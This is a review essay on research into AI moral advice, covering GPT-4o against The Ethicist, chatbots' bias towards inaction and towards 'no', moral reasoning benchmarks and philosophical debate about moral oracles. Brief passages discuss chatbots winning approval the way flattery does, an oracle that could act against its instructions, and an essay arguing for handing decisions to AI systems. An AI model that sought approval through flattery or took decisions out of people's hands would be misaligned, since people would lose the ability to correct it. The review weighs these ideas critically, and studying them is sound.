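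Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

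In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed two weaknesses of the earlier comparisons. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned Appiah's replies. They also gave the model a sample of his writing to imitate, which made style less likely to explain the results. The raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, were 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

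The two sources' usefulness ratings differed by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, which is not a significant difference. When people had to pick one of two answers, they picked the AI's 57% of the time. The public picked it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, and only the public's preference was statistically significant. The comparison included just 11 experts, so it is weak evidence of which source experts prefer.

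In another experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said, before seeing any advice, that they would rather have it from a human expert than from an AI. Among people who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were named and 46.3% did when they were hidden. Much of the initial resistance to AI advice therefore seems to be a guess about its quality that people give up once they read it.

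All of these experiments measure approval, which flattery can also win, as in the example of the financial firm's letters. Developers train chatbots on similar ratings, so their high scores in these experiments aren't surprising. The experts' ratings still suggest that the advice contains few flaws obvious to a specialist.

### Inaction and the word "no"

A chatbot's advice can read well and still depend on how the person phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Language models tend to answer "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", which is contradictory.

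The example illustrates research by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Both biases reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and tested 474 more people. They appeared again when the researchers used quarrels from the Reddit forum that supplied many of Delphi's examples.

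Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This is good evidence that the biases come from training a model to be a pleasant chatbot, though it comes from only one family of models. One likely reason is that a rater who sees a single cautious "no" can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

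Newer models are still somewhat biased toward inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers favor inaction rather than a particular outcome.

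| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which AI-simulated followers of different moral theories took opposite sides. In a random sample of all their dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions 8.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show whether the models are still more biased than people. Cheung and colleagues found the bias in GPT-4o, among other models, so its low rate here suggests that the effect depends heavily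 on the choice of dilemmas.

The order in which a model reasons also affects its advice. Gemma 3 12B's rate of double inaction went from 55% down to 33% when it had to state a moral principle before answering, and from 55% up to 81% when it had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has answered, its further reasoning tends to justify that answer. If so, the reasons a chatbot gives for its advice may not be what produced it.

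Chatbots' bias towards answering "no" has changed form. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word itself, or because it favours whichever option comes last. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these causes by asking about 20 dilemmas in many forms, with "approve" or "oppose", with "yes" or "no" first, and with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.35 million trials.

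Huang's scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. A model would get this score if it endorsed an action 4% of the time when that meant saying "yes" and 95% of the time when it meant saying "no". About three-quarters of the effect came from the word and the rest from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever the proposal was. That bias fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting.

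Huang also let the models answer in their own words, and had two other models record which option each answer favoured. Those two agreed 99.3% of the time, and the answers matched the ratings the models gave when asked how acceptable each option was. This is reassuring for people who ask for advice in ordinary prose, but less so for developers whose software, such as a guardrail, asks a model for a bare yes or no. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

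### Testing the reasoning

*Position* (2026), a review of such tests, points out that most check whether a model shares people's values, and few check whether it reasons well about what ought to be done. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), a test of values, found that 15 models had consistent moral preferences that matched neither those of ordinary people nor any established moral theory. Most leaned strongly towards helping everyone impartially. So although raters approve of chatbots' answers, chatbots are not simply reporting the average person's view.

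The most ambitious test of reasoning is MoReBench, by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, which has 1,000 dilemmas. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning. A criterion might be that the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Leading models met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria, and larger models were not reliably better.

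Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores are misleadingly low. The experts had listed what a good answer should contain, while the models had only given answers. When asked to write such lists too, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89% of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

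The reanalysis shows that models can identify most of the considerations that experts mention, but it is weaker evidence that they reason well. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and another model reviewed them. Under those criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, about the same as GPT-5.4, so the revised test may be so easy that it can't separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody has given the original task to people, so even the models' original scores may have been as good as a person's.

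Real dilemmas come mixed with irrelevant detail, which the benchmark's tidy cases leave out. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, including Lazar, added emotional stories, pointless details or unrelated chat histories to 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but hardly changed the meaning of those features, as measured by software that compares texts.

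Shaw and colleagues had earlier found that emotional distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Both results could be right, because a model may list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently. Stability also doesn't show that a model chose the right features, so Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to support that claim.

### Whether advice changes people's judgements

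People seem to follow moral advice from chatbots more than they realise. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed people one of these answers, then asked them to judge such a dilemma themselves. People's judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

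Few people have settled views about pushing a stranger off a bridge, so the advice may have swayed participants unusually easily. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home has more considerations of their own to weigh against advice. However, the experiments on AI persuasion with debaters and canvassers changed people's political views and their donations of real money.

Nobody has shown how much the bias towards inaction matters in practice. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found it, told Dolan that they had not examined how users react to the advice. An experiment could randomly assign people who are undecided about a real choice to ask a chatbot either "Should I report this?" or "Should I let this go?" If the two groups then acted differently, the wording would have affected their behaviour through the chatbot.

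### Judging what is right and predicting what people approve of

Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a chatbot could predict perfectly which advice people would approve of without making moral judgements. Sparks means judgements about what is right or good that can't be reduced to some other fact. An action may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't just mean "keeps a promise", since keeping a promise is sometimes wrong. Similarly, people can sensibly ask whether something is good even if everyone approves of it. A chatbot that learns to select advice from people's labels can't raise that question, because its training gives it no standard apart from those labels.

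Sparks makes the same objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's preferences from their behaviour and try to satisfy them. Sparks argues that cruel preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone has them.

On this account, moral judgement requires "reflective distance", the ability to step back from one's own inclinations and ask whether to act on them. Sparks thinks a system that learns to predict people's moral judgements lacks this ability and could freeze the morality of one time and place. A more promising candidate might be an agent that is always uncertain about what it ought to pursue, although Sparks admits nobody knows how to build one.

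If a moral oracle is a predictor without goals, it can't be a judge in Sparks's sense, because it has no inclinations to step back from. An oracle that could be such a judge would have motives of its own and could decide to act against its instructions, which is what oracle designers are trying to prevent.

But people who want advice may not need a judge in this sense. A smoke alarm doesn't understand fire, but it is useful because it usually goes off when there is a fire. Approval could be useful evidence about right and wrong in the same way, provided that people can check how reliable it is.

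### Accepting a moral claim on another's word

People accept a surgeon's opinion without being able to check it, but philosophers disagree about whether people should treat moral opinions the same way. Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have some claim to expertise because they know the arguments and have time to gather information. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, draw on Sarah McGrath's work to explain why moral experts are hard to identify. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but no comparable test exists for philosophers' disagreements about particular cases, general principles and what morality is.

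The philosopher Alison Hills has raised another objection, that people who accept moral advice on trust may be right without understanding why. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend said so may not know what to think about leather. A chatbot that explains its advice addresses this objection better than Delphi did, if the reader thinks the explanation through.

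Schuster and Kilov suggest that one reason people who disagree on a question could have for accepting a system's verdict is that it is likely to be correct. They compare moral labelling with face recognition. A system trained on clear photographs of Barack Obama can identify him in a blurred one that people can't make out, and researchers can confirm this because they know who is in the photograph. If the training photographs didn't include Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, the system will fail to identify him even in a clear picture. A hard moral question might be like the blurred photograph of Obama, where training on easy cases is enough, or like the photograph of Rudd, where it isn't. Nobody can tell which, because there is no answer key for hard moral questions.

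The other possible reason is political. People accept election results they dislike because the procedure was fair. If citizens debate whether past drug use should lower a patient's place on the organ waiting list and then hold a referendum, the losers have a reason to accept the result. But when a system learns a rule from thousands of labelled cases, the people who labelled them never debated that rule and couldn't have known what it would be. Schuster and Kilov conclude that neither reason supports systems trained on crowdsourced labels, on people's ratings or on a written constitution.

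The political argument is convincing for waiting lists, which bind everyone. It is weaker when someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive a sister, because that person can ignore the reply. The argument about correctness applies to human advisers too, since nobody can check a priest's or a friend's moral record against an answer key either. People could still test chatbots for consistency, far more thoroughly than they can test a friend.

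### The case for the machines

Children also learn morality largely from labelled examples. A parent says "that was unkind" or "well done for sharing", and the child gradually extends the words to new cases. If learning from other people's labels ruled out moral judgement, it would be hard to explain how anyone acquires it.

A good predictor of considered judgement could also be more consistent than any person. As Schuster and Kilov acknowledge, whether someone gets a traffic fine, a passing grade or a kidney can depend on who decides. People in the kidney surveys often reversed their answers within two weeks. A system that predicted what a person would say when rested, informed and unhurried might represent their values better than an answer they gave on a bad day. Rewording a question can reverse a current chatbot's advice, but developers can measure and reduce this inconsistency.

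Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. It adds that they should revise their values through philosophical argument, because otherwise they might make today's moral mistakes permanent. The handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, had coherent preferences, were good at philosophy and had made lower-stakes decisions well.

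Bentham's Bulldog thinks advice alone would not be enough, because most people probably wouldn't care if a superintelligent system told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. This is a serious objection to moral oracles, which can improve the world only as far as people act on the advice. But people can ignore bad advice just as easily, and they would lose that protection if they handed decisions over to the system.

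The proposal's main weakness is verification. One suggested check is to ask professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best people. That would again measure approval, and philosophers might reject a correct conclusion because it was strange. Another objection is that a handover would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate decisions to representatives. But voters can remove representatives whose judgement they come to distrust.

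### A wife's wages in 1800

Under English common law in 1800, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband. Nearly everyone accepted this at the time, though hardly anyone in England would defend it now. If researchers in 1800 had collected labels on thousands of everyday cases, including one in which a weaver buys himself a coat with his wife's wages without asking her, most people would have labelled the purchase acceptable. A selector trained on those labels would have given the same label and, like Delphi, would still have scored well on held-out cases.

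Collecting more labels would not have helped. Schuster and Kilov discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that majorities become more reliable as they grow if each voter is more likely than not to be right. The majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Some people accepted the rule because they thought women couldn't manage money, and the many widows who ran shops were evidence against that. A system that predicted how people would judge if they knew more about these widows might have disagreed with the labels. Labels from wives would also have added information, although many wives accepted the rule too.

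A system could also have looked for conflicts among people's moral judgements. People in 1800 agreed that a worker should keep what he earned and that a widow's wages were her own, which fit badly with the rule that a wife's wages belonged to her husband. But consistency doesn't settle which judgement to give up, since people could also have achieved it by taking wages away from widows, or by insisting that marriage makes the difference. The system would need some further principle, such as giving less weight to people who benefit from a rule, and it would have to get that principle from somebody or find it in the arguments people made.

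Those arguments already existed. Mary Wollstonecraft had attacked the law in a novel published in 1798, so a language model trained on the writing of the time could have learned the case against it. Training the model on human approval would then have made it less likely to present that case. Suppose the pretrained model gave a 5% probability to an answer like Wollstonecraft's, and raters rewarded the conventional answer with 1 and hers with 0. If training included a KL penalty of strength 0.1 for departing from the pretrained model, the probability of her answer would fall to about one in 400,000. A developer who wanted moral advice better than the conventional views of its time would have to preserve such minority answers and judge them by their arguments.

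People faced much the same limit. The reformers who persuaded Parliament to change the law in 1870 and 1882 had facts, complaints, inconsistencies and other people's arguments to work with, but no labels from the future. A wife had one advantage over a selector, because the rule cost her money and so gave her a reason to question it. But most people never questioned it, and a typical neighbour asked for advice in 1800 would have given the same answer as the selector.

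Today's labels probably contain errors of the same kind. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society without serious moral mistakes, and both that essay and Sparks suggest the treatment of animals as a possible example. Researchers could test whether a system can get beyond the views of its time by training a language model only on text from before 1800. They would give it facts that people learned later, ask it to look for conflicts among the moral views it had read, and see which practices it condemned. They would have to score its answers against the judgements of people today, so the test could show whether the model anticipated our views but not whether our views are right.
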